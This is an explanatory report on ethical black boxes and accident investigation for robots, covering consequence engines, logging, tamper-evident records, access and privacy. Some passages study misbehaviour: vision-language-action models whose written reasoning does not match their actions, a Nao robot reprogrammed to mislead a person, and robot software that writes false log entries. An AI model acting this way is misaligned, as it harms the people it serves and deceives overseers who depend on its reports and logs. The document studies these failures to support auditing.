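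The list of options may also be incomplete. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) contrasts the e-puck engine, which tested every destination in a grid, with a later one on Nao humanoid robots, which tested only a sample. If the best action is missing from a Nao's record, the engine may never have tested it, in which case the fault would lie in the sampling rather than the values.

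Keeping all this takes little storage. Thirty options twice a second come to 5.2 million a day, and at 20 bytes each they take up about 104 MB, far less than a day's camera images. If the robot saved the full list only when the engine predicted danger, then a robot that overlooked a danger would leave no record of the other options it had considered.

### The ethical layer and what people can check

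Winfield's team tested its robots by running them, but no number of runs can prove that a robot will always take the least harmful option. Dennis and colleagues therefore rebuilt the engine to allow *model checking*, a method in which software searches every possible execution of a program for one that breaks a stated rule.

Their version replaces the weighted sum with an order of priority. For each action *a* and each type of actor *h*, such as humans or robots, it adds up the severity of the predicted outcomes:

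*S*(*a*, *h*) = sum of the severities of all outcomes that *a* has for actors of type *h*

The robot keeps the actions with the lowest total for humans, then, among those, the ones with the lowest total for robots. Of the remaining actions, it takes the one that brings it closest to its goal. This order ensures that a large benefit to the robot never outweighs a small harm to a person, which could happen in a weighted sum with badly chosen weights.

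The researchers tested this on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the centre, where each of two simulated humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at every step. They proved that the robot always reached its target. They could not prove that the humans never fell, because sometimes the hole lay between the robot and the person. They did prove that a human did not fall if the robot's software registered that the human was in danger and that a safe path to that human existed. Dennis and colleagues point out that this held for both humans partly by luck, because the robot's first move always took it to the same corner. These proofs apply only to the small simulated world and would not cover a real robot whose sensors missed the hole.

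Bremner, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2019) continued this line of work in *On Proactive, Transparent, and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, which presents an ethical layer, a separate component on top of a robot's existing controller. In Vanderelst and Winfield's (2017) version, the layer generates possible actions, predicts their outcomes, evaluates these against explicit rules, and can then block or enforce an action. The title of the 2019 paper gives three aims. The robot should step in before harm occurs, people should be able to inspect its reasoning, and that reasoning should be open to the kind of proof just described. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) cites the paper. The systems it formalises and verifies include a Nao robot's reasoning about a human approaching a hazard, and its code is public.

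Explicit reasoning also makes the log checkable. Dennis and colleagues wrote down a property that, in effect, allows the engine to select an action that lets a human fall only if every other action would also let a human fall. A simple program could test every stored decision against this property after an accident, or a runtime monitor could do so while the robot is operating. If any record fails, the software did not follow its rule.

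People can also criticise the values because they can see them. With the danger values from the hole scenario, three low-speed collisions add up to 12, while one fall counts as 10. A robot that adds severities would therefore let one person fall into the hole to avoid bumping into three. Few people would accept that, but a model checker would not flag it because the program is following its rule, so a person has to read the values to find the problem.

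### Answering "Why did you do that?"

In *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (Robohub, 2015), Winfield admits that his robot "cannot justify those decisions post-hoc". He uses the philosopher James Moor's four categories of ethical agent, which are, from lowest to highest, machines whose use has ethical effects, machines designed to avoid harm, machines that can reason about ethics, and agents that make moral judgements and justify them. Winfield places his robot in the third category and only adult humans of sound mind in the fourth.

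A decision record lets a robot answer some questions, though it does not lift the robot into the top category. Koeman and colleagues (2020) propose a "Why did you do that?" button that would let a user ask the robot directly. The robot in the sample record could then reply entirely from stored fields: "I bumped into you because I predicted that you would fall into the hole if I did anything else."

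People also often ask why a robot did one thing rather than another. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025), a dataset of users' questions, includes "Why did you decide to pick an orange and not any other fruit?" In the dataset, 28% of why-questions name an alternative in this way. A robot that stored only its choice could not answer them truthfully. It would have to run its reasoning again, perhaps with different software, or make up a plausible reply.

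"Why" also has more than one meaning. *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021), a survey, uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "how come?" and "what for?" If a care robot stops in the hallway and its user asks why, "my front sensor stopped working" answers the first and "to avoid running into you" answers the second. According to the survey, "what for?" is particularly important for users. An investigator is more likely to need "how come?", so the button can't replace the full record.

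The button also conflicts with the one-way rule if the robot has to read its own recorder to answer. A damaged entry, for example, might crash the speech software. Read-only access prevents the robot from altering the evidence, but information still flows from the recorder to the robot, which the rule forbids.

One possible answer is to keep a read-only copy outside the recorder. The software would send each decision record to the recorder and to a separate store at the same time, and the button would use only the separate store. *Towards Morally Sensitive Action Selection for Autonomous Social Robots* (2015) describes a system that could work this way. The system keeps its own trace of the robot's actions and any states that may have violated a norm, and produces justifications from that trace.

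The two stores may differ, for example if one fills up first. The builder should give each decision the same identifying number in both, so an investigator can compare them. The recorder should also log the user's question and the robot's answer as new events. If the robot told the woman it had called for help when it had not, she may have stopped trying to reach the phone, and the answer would then be one of the causes of her injury.

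### When the stated reason may not be the cause

In a consequence engine, the scores determine the choice, so a complete log of the scores records what caused it. A vision-language-action model has no list of scored options. Some of these models write text before each movement that describes the scene and the next step. This text may not show what caused the movement, even if a builder copies it into the decision field as the reason.

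*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls a robot's written reasoning functional if it improves the robot's performance, and faithful if it reflects the process that selected the action. Research on language models has found that a plausible written rationale need not reflect the computation that produced the answer. For robots, *Do What You Say* (2025) introduced the term "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap" for the mismatch between a written plan and the physical result of the model's actions.

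One way to test whether a model's reasoning influences its actions is to interrupt it. *Fast ECoT* (2025) forces a model to produce an action after none, some or all of its reasoning steps, and measures how far each early action is from the final one. A large difference suggests that the later steps mattered. A faster variant, which produced reasoning and actions out of step, generally scored lower, probably because its text lagged behind changes in the scene. But such differences show only that the text changed the action, and the action may still not follow what the text says.

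In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested for this using DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a simulated robot arm and writes new text before every ten steps of movement. In 100 episodes, they either let the model use its own text or replaced it.

| Text given to the model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| The model's own | 86% |
| Correct reasoning | 89% |
| Own text with the intended action reversed, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% |
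| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

None of the differences is statistically significant, though with 100 episodes the test could have missed an effect of up to about 10 percentage points. Still, reversing "grasp" and "release" should have ruined the arm's performance if it had been following its text. The text did have some effect, since gibberish changed the gripper command in 22% of the movement sequences, but the changes had no clear relation to the text's meaning.

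Karnik and colleagues also compared what the model wrote about its gripper with what the gripper did next. When the text described an intention to grasp or release, the fingers moved accordingly in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and moved no more than 2 mm in the rest. The 9.0% figure may exaggerate the problem, since a model could write "grasp the pot" while the arm is still moving towards it. This explanation is less convincing for releases, because the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened. An investigator who took "release the cup" in the log to mean that the robot had let go would usually be wrong.

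Yet changing the reasoning text can change what the same model does. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) gave DeepThinkVLA wrong instructions, such as to turn on a cream cheese box instead of a stove. It completed the original tasks in only 11.5% of episodes. When the researchers kept the wrong instructions but inserted the reasoning text the model had produced from the correct ones, success rose to 59.3%. Each figure comes from 600 simulated episodes across ten tasks, and the success rate rose on all ten.

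The two results are compatible. In the experiment by Trinh and colleagues, all ten tasks used the same scene, so when the instruction was wrong, only the inserted text gave the right goal. In the tests by Karnik and colleagues, the model still had a correct instruction and didn't need the text. Whether a stated reason influenced an action therefore depends on what other information the model had.

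How much correcting the reasoning changes behaviour also depends on the model. Karnik and colleagues trained a separate program to detect faulty reasoning and steer the model towards better reasoning as it wrote. With DeepThinkVLA, the share of correct statements about whether the gripper was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, but the share of tasks completed barely changed, from 78.9% to 78.3% over 1,509 episodes. With Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model, correct reasoning rose from 75.9% to 90.0%, and collisions fell from 15.3% to 10.7% in the 300 simulated drives that had been hardest for the model. Over all 888 drives, the fall in collisions was small and not significant. Another AI model judged which reasoning was correct, so the percentages for correct reasoning depend partly on its judgement.

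A builder could try to remove the mismatch through training. Foutter and colleagues first asked a person to compare 200 pairs of outputs from an Alpamayo model before and after further training. The newer version often planned better paths even where its reasoning was no better or had become worse. The researchers then trained a critic to check whether a driving model's scene description, justification, chosen manoeuvre and path agreed, and rewarded a model for agreement. On about 20,000 German driving scenes, 61.4% of that model's outputs were fully consistent, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded only for accurate paths.

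The gain is much less certain in dangerous situations. In 66 scenes with artificial hazards, such as a fallen cyclist, this model recognised the hazard and responded accordingly in about five (7.6%), compared with about three (4.6%) for Alpamayo 1.5. Foutter and colleagues also caution that consistency between the text and the action does not prove that the text caused the action, because a model can compute its action by a route that bypasses the text and still write something that matches.

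For these robots, the recorder should store the text in its own field, as one of the model's outputs, and leave the reason field empty. After an accident, investigators can run the same model on the recorded images and instruction, first with the original text, then with the text removed or corrected. If the robot's movement changes in the direction the new text describes, the original reasoning probably contributed to the accident. If the movement stays the same, something else caused the accident. If the model's output varies randomly, investigators will have to repeat each run many times.

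### What a log would reveal if someone changed the robot's values

Explicit reasoning has its own weakness, because a few lines of code determine how the robot treats people. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) showed in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* that those lines are easy to change.

The experiment was a game with two buttons on the floor, only one of them correct. A Nao robot acting as assistant had the correct answer. A second Nao played a person who did not know the answer and walked to one of the buttons. About once a second, the assistant's ethical layer compared five options: do nothing, go to the left or right button, or point to the left or right button. It predicted the person's destination from her direction of movement, and assumed she would go to whichever button the assistant pointed to.

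The layer then scored the predicted result for the person and for the robot:

*q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

Here *d* is the predicted final distance in metres from the wrong button. Someone who ends up on the wrong button scores 0.08, and someone who ends up a metre or more away scores almost 1. If the best and worst options differed by more than 0.2, the robot carried out the best one. The researchers produced three different robots by changing the one line that turned these scores into a total.

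| Version | Total score | Person heads for correct button | Person heads for wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The person's score | Robot does nothing | Robot points to the correct button |
| Competitive | The robot's own score | Robot takes the correct button and blocks her | Robot takes the correct button |
| Aggressive | Minus the person's score | Robot points to the wrong button | Robot does nothing |

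If the log recorded only actions, investigators would be slow to identify the aggressive robot. An entry such as "pointed left" could mean help or sabotage, depending on which button was correct, and "did nothing" could mean a fault. Investigators would have to notice, over many games, that the robot interfered only when the person was about to win.

A full decision record would expose the change to the rule in one game. If the person is heading for the correct button, the record would contain a score for her of almost 1 if the robot does nothing and 0.08 if it points to the wrong button, but would show that the robot pointed anyway. Investigators could feed the recorded predictions into the approved version of the rule, and any difference between its choice and the robot's would reveal the change. The recorder should therefore store the separate scores, the total, and a digest of the code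 that combines the scores.

This test assumes that no one has tampered with the robot's predictions. Someone could leave the rule unchanged but alter the prediction software to forecast that the person would win by going to the wrong button. Under the approved rule, the robot would then point to that button, and the recalculation would not detect a problem. Comparing the predictions with the outcomes would reveal the tampering, because the person would keep losing games that the robot had predicted she would win. An intruder who could also alter the log might hide both changes.

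In the published version of the paper, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) note that a user or support engineer might choose harmful settings, by mistake or on purpose, so they recommend that robots have no adjustable ethics settings. If a robot does have them, the recorder should log the old and new values, the time, and the account that made the change. They worry most about an attacker who alters the rules of a whole fleet of driverless cars. They conclude that such risks raise "serious doubts over the wisdom of embedding ethical decision making" in safety-critical robots.

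They argue that explicit rules put control of a robot's conduct in a small target, but a small target is also easier to inspect. If someone retrains a learned model to treat people worse, a digest will show that the model file has changed, but nobody can read the new values in it the way they can read a minus sign in a rule.

A dishonest manufacturer is harder to catch in either case. If the harmful rule was in the robot from the start, the approved version contains it too, and the recalculation will match. Vanderelst and Winfield see no technical remedy for this and rely on standards and the fear of exposure. The scores could still expose the manufacturer if the recorder stores them and someone outside the company can read them.

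## Protecting the record and controlling who reads it

A robot's log can expose a dishonest manufacturer only if it still exists, nobody has changed it and someone outside the company can read it. The draft standard calls for a system that records data "securely", but that word covers four separate requirements:

- *Survival*: the record outlasts the accident.
- *Completeness*: every event that belongs in the record is there.
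- *Integrity*: nobody has changed the record since the recorder wrote it.
- *Access*: the people entitled to read the record can do so, and nobody else can.

A recorder can meet one of these requirements and fail another. Encryption won't preserve the record if the robot falls downstairs and its storage breaks, and a perfect log on the manufacturer's server is useless to a family who can't access it.

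The draft by Winfield and colleagues doesn't cover the recorder's hardware, so it sets no requirements for surviving an accident. It also allows the recorder to be a software module that runs alongside the robot's control system, so a spilled pan of soup could destroy both the robot and its log. A separate computer with its own power supply is safer. But software often holds new records in temporary memory before writing them to permanent storage, so a power cut can erase the last few seconds of records, which investigators need most. A builder can test for this by cutting the power at a hundred random moments and counting the missing records each time.

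The recorder can number its records and write one at fixed intervals even when nothing has changed, so that a gap shows the recorder stopped. However, an unbroken series doesn't prove that the robot reported everything to the recorder. To check that, investigators need an independent source, such as the log of a smart-home hub that exchanged messages with the robot.

### What the draft's checksum can detect

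The checksum in the draft protects only the record's integrity, and only against accidental damage. The draft specifies a 64-bit non-cryptographic hash, but the eight-character checksum field has room for only 32 bits. With 32 bits, the chance that a record garbled by a storage fault still matches its checksum is roughly 1 in 4.3 billion.

Someone who edits the record deliberately can recalculate the checksum. Suppose an engineer changes "did not call for help" to "called for help". The checksum function is public and needs no password, so she runs it on the new text and stores the result. Each checksum covers only its own record, so all the others still match. She could also delete a whole record and correct the total in the data data record.

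Keeping a copy of each checksum elsewhere wouldn't reliably stop her, because she could write a false record and try different characters in a field that the draft lets manufacturers define until the checksum matched the true record's. With a 32-bit checksum, this takes about 4.3 billion attempts on average, or around seven minutes at 10 million attempts a second.

A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 makes this search infeasible. But replacing the draft's function with SHA-256 isn't enough, because she can recalculate a SHA-256 digest just as easily. The digests also have to depend on one another, and at least one must be stored where she can't change it.

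### A chain of three records

In a hash chain, the recorder calculates each digest from the new record and the previous digest:

*h*(*i*) = H(*h*(*i* − 1) || *r*(*i*))

Here *r*(*i*) is record number *i*, H is a cryptographic hash function, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. The chain begins with a fixed value, *h*(0). The following example uses invented four-character digests, whereas a SHA-256 digest has 64 characters.

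| Record | Contents | Previous digest | New digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:03:05, person on floor | 0000 | 3fa1 |
| 2 | 14:03:06, decision: do not call for help | 3fa1 | 9c07 |
| 3 | 14:03:20, moving to charger | 9c07 | e25b |

An investigator checks the chain by starting from 0000 and recalculating every digest.

If the engineer edits record 2 to read "call for help", its digest becomes 71d4, which doesn't match the stored 9c07. If she replaces the stored digest with 71d4, record 3's digest becomes b830, which doesn't match the stored e25b, so she has to replace that too. The chain is then valid again, but it ends in b830 instead of e25b.

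If she deletes record 2, record 3 follows record 1 and its digest becomes 48ce. She can again replace the stored value to produce a valid chain with a different ending. Truncating the log is even easier, because removing record 3 leaves the first two records valid without any recalculation. The chain then ends in 9c07.

All three forgeries change the final digest, so an investigator with a reliable copy of e25b can detect each of them. If the investigator has only the robot's own log, they won't be able to detect any of the forgeries if the engineer was careful.

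A circular recorder should keep the digest of the last record it overwrote, because an investigator needs it to check the oldest remaining record. The chained records should also contain digests of images rather than the images themselves, so that the recorder can delete an old image without breaking the chain.

### The copy outside the robot

The outside copy can be very small because the latest digest depends on every earlier record. The recorder could send that 32-byte digest, with the record number and the time, to the resident's phone and an independent time-stamping service. Neither would need to store the log or be able to read it.

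A copy of the digest protects only the records written before the copy was made. If the recorder sends a digest every ten minutes, someone who reaches the robot four minutes after an accident may be able to rewrite the record of the accident. The recorder should therefore send an extra digest after a jolt or a motor fault. A robot that has lost its connection, like the care robot in the fictional case, can't send anything, so the recorder could also show its current digest on a small display for the first person on the scene to photograph.

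Even a valid chain with a reliable outside copy can't show that an entry was true when the recorder wrote it. If a dirty camera made the robot miss a person and record "no person detected", the chain would preserve that error. A manufacturer could also write software that logs "called for help" without making a call. To catch this, investigators would have to compare the log with other evidence, such as the phone company's records.

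### Anchoring logs on a blockchain

The phone and the time-stamping service work as witnesses only if everyone in a later dispute trusts at least one of them. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) instead propose a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain so that no single party can secretly rewrite it. They designed their recorder for software agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks with tools such as databases and command lines.

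Their recorder chains the events and groups them into batches, usually of 100. It then builds a Merkle tree for each batch by combining the digests in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until only one is left. The recorder links this final digest to that of the previous batch and publishes the result, a step known as anchoring. The operator can prove that an event belongs to a batch of 100 by supplying seven other digests, without revealing the other 99 events.

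The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 synthetic events at ten positions and measured how often each version of the system noticed.

| Tampering | Hash chain only | With Merkle trees | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Producing a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

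The chain alone missed changes to the last event, because each event's digest is stored only in the event after it. The chain's other detection rates should be read with caution, because the simulated tamperer evidently didn't recalculate the later digests. Someone who did would have left a valid chain, as in the three-record example. The Merkle trees likewise help only if the tamperer can't replace their final digests, which is why an outside copy of those digests matters.

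Recording an event took a median of about 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for plain logging. At 50 records a second, recording would take about 0.25% of a processor's time, though a robot's small computer would probably be slower than the test machine. Building and signing an anchor transaction took up to about 30 milliseconds, which is a good reason to keep this work off the processor that controls the motors.

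Bindschaedler and colleagues project a cost of $6,885 per 100,000 events on Ethereum and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it, based on the fees that 100 test transactions would have incurred. At the lower price, anchoring a home robot's log every 100 seconds would cost about $720 a year, which is hard to justify when sending a digest to a time-stamping service is much cheaper. The researchers accept that such a service may be the better choice if both sides have agreed on it beforehand, and the contract for a care robot could name one.

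A robot builder shouldn't copy this list of recorded data unchanged, because it omits the model's reasoning text. Investigators of a robot accident would need that text to rerun the model with and without it. The omission is deliberate, partly because AI companies may prohibit customers from logging the text.

### Proving which software was running

Anchoring protects a log after the robot's software has written it, but the software may have written false entries. For example, it could record the digest of the approved model while running a different one. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) proposes to check for this through attestation, a procedure that uses a security chip. As the computer starts up, the chip accumulates digests of the software it loads. The chip then signs them with its own key, and an independent verifier compares them with the approved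 values.

Sokolov also has the chip's signature cover a digest of the recorded outcome and a fresh random number from the verifier. He tried four cases:

- With the approved software and a fresh number, the verifier accepted the statement.
- With a different digest in place of the approved model's, it reported a mismatch.
- With an old statement in reply to a new number, it reported that the statement had expired.
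- With a false outcome attached to a genuine statement, it rejected the combination.

The experiment used a software imitation of the chip on one workstation, an invented action record, and a placeholder digest instead of a real model file. It shows that the procedure can work but gives no evidence about the security of a real chip or robot. Attestation also doesn't show whether the robot's sensors were working, since a robot running an approved model would pass even if its camera were covered.

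Attestation is harder to apply to a robot that keeps learning, because its model soon stops matching the approved digest. In *Governable Individuals*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) suggest tying the robot's identity to a digest of its permissions instead, including what it may do and which bodies it may control. The robot could learn freely within those limits, but widening them would require the operator's signature and change the digest. The system they cite as an example is their own, and they tell readers to take that into account. The digest would help investigators find out whether someone had given the robot more authority, but not which version of the model caused an accident.

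### RODEO and a robot that proves its work

In *RODEO*, Groshev and Castelló Ferrer (2026) used a physical wheeled robot with an arm to pick up rubbish in a university laboratory and drop it into a smart bin. After each job, the robot submitted its log as proof. A program on a local server replayed the log in a simulator and checked the robot's path, its arm movements, the release of the gripper and a confirmation from the bin. If everything matched, a program on a blockchain paid the robot 100 tokens, which it could spend on recharging its battery.

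Over three days in September 2025, the robot completed 51 cleaning jobs and 8 charging sessions. Checking a cleaning job took a median of 1.1 minutes. This shows that a robot can submit its logs for routine checking, but the researchers didn't report any attempts to deceive the checker. Groshev and Castelló Ferrer concede that false messages or a replayed recording of an earlier job could pass the check. The smart bin is the most useful part of the design for an accident investigator, because its confirmation comes from a second machine. But that confirmation reaches the checker inside the robot's own log, so a tamperer could forge it. The design would be safer if the bin signed its message or sent it to the checker separately.

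RODEO's blockchain records the task number and the location of the log file, but the file itself is stored elsewhere. Bindschaedler and colleagues say their own system also depends on logs kept off the blockchain. A digest on a blockchain can prove that a log existed, but it doesn't oblige anyone to hand the log over.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A manufacturer can hold the crucial data and still fail to produce it. This happened in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. As Insurance Journal (2026) reports, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, when he bent down to look for his phone and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked vehicle and then a young couple, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

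The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) explains that after a crash, a Tesla's computer normally packs its data into a file called a snapshot and sends it to the company. Tesla can turn the snapshot into a video of what the car's systems detected and did. Angulo and Benavides Leon's family began asking for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla said that it had searched its servers under two identification numbers, found no snapshot, and concluded that the car had never sent one.

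In August 2024, the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the entire snapshot and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash, so Tesla had possessed it all along. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that a self-described hacker working in a Starbucks found the snapshot.

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of deliberately withholding the data and trying to destroy it. Judge Beth Bloom was not persuaded, but she found that Tesla had been negligent in failing to locate the snapshot and ordered it to pay the resulting costs. She refused to decide the case against the company as a punishment. By then the plaintiffs had all the data they had requested, three months before the trial.

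In August 2025, a jury returned a $243 million verdict against Tesla over a fatal crash. Fortune (2025) reports that the jury found the driver mostly to blame but also held Tesla responsible, and that Tesla later argued that evidence suggesting it had hidden or lost data was prejudicial and irrelevant. Judge Bloom upheld the verdict. Tesla has asked an appeals court to overturn it (Curley, 2026).

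The problem was access to the record, which survived in two places. Nothing in the order suggests that anyone had altered it. A hash chain could have helped to show that the recovered copy was genuine, but the plaintiffs couldn't have learned from it that Tesla had another. They might have learned that from an upload receipt. Whenever a robot uploads a log, the manufacturer's server should return a signed receipt containing the file's identifier and digest, and the recorder should pass this to the owner. An injured person could then prove that the company had received the file and tell it exactly what to look for.

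The robot should also keep its own copy after the upload. According to PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit*, Tesla's cars at the time routinely marked the local crash data for deletion once they had uploaded it. Anyone who recovers a robot after an accident should keep it offline and copy its storage before switching it on, since the robot might overwrite or delete the evidence. The plaintiffs' specialist in that case worked from such a copy.

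Investigators who have a robot's log still depend on the manufacturer if no one else can read it. Fortune (2018) reported that US crash investigators needed Tesla's help to read data its cars had stored in a proprietary format. A robot manufacturer should publish its log format and give an outside body any software needed to read it.

### Recording in homes and workplaces

Making the record easier to obtain puts the privacy of everyone in it at risk. The draft standard has fields for camera images, sound clips and the words people say to the robot, but it doesn't specify encryption or who may read this data.

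Many of the people in the record never agreed to be recorded. A care robot's owner may accept the recorder, but her visitors, her cleaner and the man who delivers her shopping have had no say. The robot should have a visible recording light and a button that pauses images and sound. It can keep recording motor and distance data during the pause, so there is still evidence if it collides with something. It should also log the pause itself, or an investigator may mistake the gap for a fault.

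Children need stricter protection because they can't properly consent and may tell a robot things they wouldn't tell their parents. If the parents can read every conversation, they can use the recorder to spy on the child. It is simpler to keep no continuous record of speech in any home with children than to have the robot recognise children's voices and delete them, which would mean analysing the voice of everyone in the house.

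At work, the employer usually owns the robot and controls its log. A hospital robot that records its position and camera images all day also records where each nurse was and how long they took for lunch. Nurses who expect their manager to read the log have good reason to cover the camera or avoid the robot. The employer should agree not to use the log to assess performance, and the system should enforce that agreement by requiring someone else's permission to open the log.

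One workable set of access rules would be:

| Reader | What they can read | When |
|---|---|---|
| Resident or patient | The robot's decisions about them and what it told them | At any time |
| Maintenance engineer | Battery, motor and fault data | During a repair |
| Employer | Number and type of incidents | Routinely |
| Investigator | All data from the period around an incident | After two key holders agree |

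The recorder has to encrypt the data to enforce such rules. It can use public-key encryption, in which one key encrypts the data and a different key decrypts it. The recorder needs only the encryption key, so someone who steals the robot can't read its log. Bindschaedler and colleagues give every event its own key, which lets an operator disclose three events out of a thousand. But they derive these keys from a key for the whole batch, and anyone who obtains that key can read every event in the batch. They admit that the scheme protects undisclosed events only in a cooperative audit, not if a court demands the batch key.

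The manufacturer should not hold the unlocking key alone either, because it could then refuse to open the log or read it in secret. *Secret sharing* divides a key among several people. Suppose the key is the number 40. The system picks a random number, say 7, and draws the line *y* = 40 + 7*x*. It gives the resident the line's value at *x* = 1, which is 47, the manufacturer the value at *x* = 2, which is 54, and an independent investigator the value at *x* = 3, which is 61. Any two of them can reconstruct the line and find the key, which is its value at *x* = 0. One person alone can't, because a line from any possible key could pass through a single point. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that prevents one person's value from revealing anything about the key.

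With this arrangement, the resident and the investigator could open the record even if the manufacturer refused. If the resident has died, her share is still needed, so she should leave a copy with a relative or a lawyer. In a workplace, a staff representative could hold the third share. Each time someone opens the record, the system should log who they are and which data they read.

The recorder should delete data on a fixed schedule except after an incident, when it should keep data from the relevant period until the investigation ends. Some laws set minimum retention periods. Copies on other machines have to follow the same schedule, or the deleted data will survive there. The operator can also make encrypted copies unreadable by destroying the key, but must destroy both the batch key and whatever produced it, because the system can otherwise recalculate the deleted event keys. The digests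 can remain so that the chain can still be checked. However, anyone can work out a very short entry, such as "yes" or "no", by hashing both options and comparing the results with the digest, so the recorder should add random characters to the entry before hashing it.

### Does the recorder become a surveillance device?

Critics can object that none of these rules will last. A care robot may work for years without a serious accident, and all that time it records someone's private life. Other people will want the recordings: an insurer disputing a claim, relatives arguing over a will, the police, an employer looking for a reason to dismiss someone. Two key holders can agree to misuse the data, and a court can order them to open it. Those who depend on the robot most would have the least privacy, since they can't easily send it away.

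However, the robot needs cameras and microphones to do its job, and its manufacturer may already collect data from them for its own purposes. Tesla's car sent its data to the company, while Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon obtained the snapshot only well over a year after first asking for it. Removing the ethical black box would not stop this kind of collection, but it would take away the resident's own evidence. If the recorder stores a short, encrypted history inside the robot and two people are needed to open it, she has that evidence and the manufacturer gets no new data to read.

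This reply is convincing for sensor readings and decisions but much less so for continuous images and sound, which the robot might otherwise discard within seconds. A builder can hold images and sound in a temporary buffer and save them only when an event sets off a trigger, but this may lose the pictures of a fall that doesn't set it off. A woman who lives alone and falls often may reasonably choose a longer recording, as long as she can pause it when she has visitors.

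## Investigating a robot accident with the record

Once the key holders have opened a robot's log, someone still has to work out what caused the accident. The log may show that a care robot lost its network connection in the early afternoon, but it takes other evidence to establish whether that made any difference to the woman on the floor. In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield and colleagues set out a draft procedure for social robots, based on the way investigators already work in transport and healthcare. The investigators

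1. gather information from witnesses, the robot's log, the scene and the organisation that runs the place;
2. establish the facts and analyse their causes;
3. draw conclusions;
4. see that someone carries out the remedies, if any are needed.

Accident investigators want to know what happened, why it happened and how to stop it happening again. To find out why, they look well beyond the robot. Many use the "Swiss cheese" model, in which each safeguard, such as an alarm, a training course or a regulation, is a slice with holes in it. An accident happens when the holes line up, so investigators look for the weakness in each slice and the reason for it.

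### Who investigates, and why they leave blame to others

Winfield and colleagues would expect five people on the team:

- an independent lead investigator with experience of accidents;
- an independent expert on human-robot interaction;
- an independent expert on robot hardware and software;
- a senior manager from the place where the accident happened;
- a senior engineer from the robot's manufacturer.

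A child psychologist or a senior healthcare specialist might join the investigation team, depending on the accident. Teams that once investigated fatal crashes involving sleepy drivers worked without the carmaker's help. That is impractical for automated cars because investigators need the manufacturer's help with the autopilot and its data.

The manager and the manufacturer's engineer have information that the others need, but both have an interest in the outcome. If the cause turns out to be the care home's cleaning routine, the manager will be judging her own rules. A safer arrangement would have these two supply information and correct factual errors, while the three independent members write the conclusions.

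The team should keep blame out of its inquiry, as aviation investigators do. Winfield and colleagues note that airlines and hospitals often have a safety team independent of the managers who run daily operations. In the fictional case below, an important piece of evidence comes from a cleaner who wiped the robot with disinfectant. If she thought she might lose her job over it, she could decide not to mention the disinfectant.

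The injured woman could still sue over the harm, but the court would hold its own inquiry. An interview conducted only for the safety inquiry can stay confidential. The log is harder to restrict, because the robot recorded it before anyone opened an inquiry and it is useful to both inquiries. A rule that protects witnesses would therefore need separate terms for who may use the log, and for what.

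Most investigations are small. The National Health Service in England receives reports of more than 2 million safety incidents a year, of which about 50,000 cause moderate to severe harm or death. Hospitals and airlines investigate minor incidents and near misses themselves, within days or weeks, while a national body may take months or years to investigate a major accident. A robot operator could also investigate minor incidents itself, but an internal inquiry normally covers only one organisation. A care home investigating alone could change its cleaning routine but could not examine the manufacturer's design of the robot.

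In 2020, it was unclear whom to call to investigate a serious robot accident. Winfield and colleagues suggested England's care regulator or Britain's workplace-safety regulator, but doubted that either had the expertise. They also wanted someone to count robot accidents and near misses. In *Paris conference on Safe and Ethical AI*, Winfield (2025) reports that he successfully lobbied for the conference's call to action to include mandatory incident reporting, though this is still far from having an agency to investigate accidents.

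### Building a why-because graph

For the second stage, Winfield and colleagues chose Why-Because Analysis, a method that Peter Ladkin and others developed for accidents in systems of people and machines. The investigators list the facts and link each one to its effects. The list includes "unevents", things that should have happened but did not, such as a call for help. The investigators then agree on what the accident was, put it at the top of a graph, and work downwards by asking why it happened, then why each cause happened. They will probably have to redraw the graph several times.

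The investigators check each link with a counterfactual test, asking whether the effect would have happened without the cause. If it would, the supposed cause probably doesn't belong there. The encyclopedia article *Why–because analysis* describes a second check, the causal sufficiency test, in which the investigators ask whether the effect is bound to happen whenever all the listed causes happen. If it isn't, a cause is missing from the list. For example, a wet floor does not fully explain why a robot skidded into someone if the same robot crosses a wet floor every morning without skidding. The investigators would have to look for another cause, such as worn tyres or a higher speed.

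Investigators can also prove formally that a graph's logic is correct, but the proof can't correct a factual error, such as a witness's mistake about which room the robot was in. Winfield and colleagues therefore want physical evidence to back up any causal claim that rests on testimony.

### Rose's two accidents

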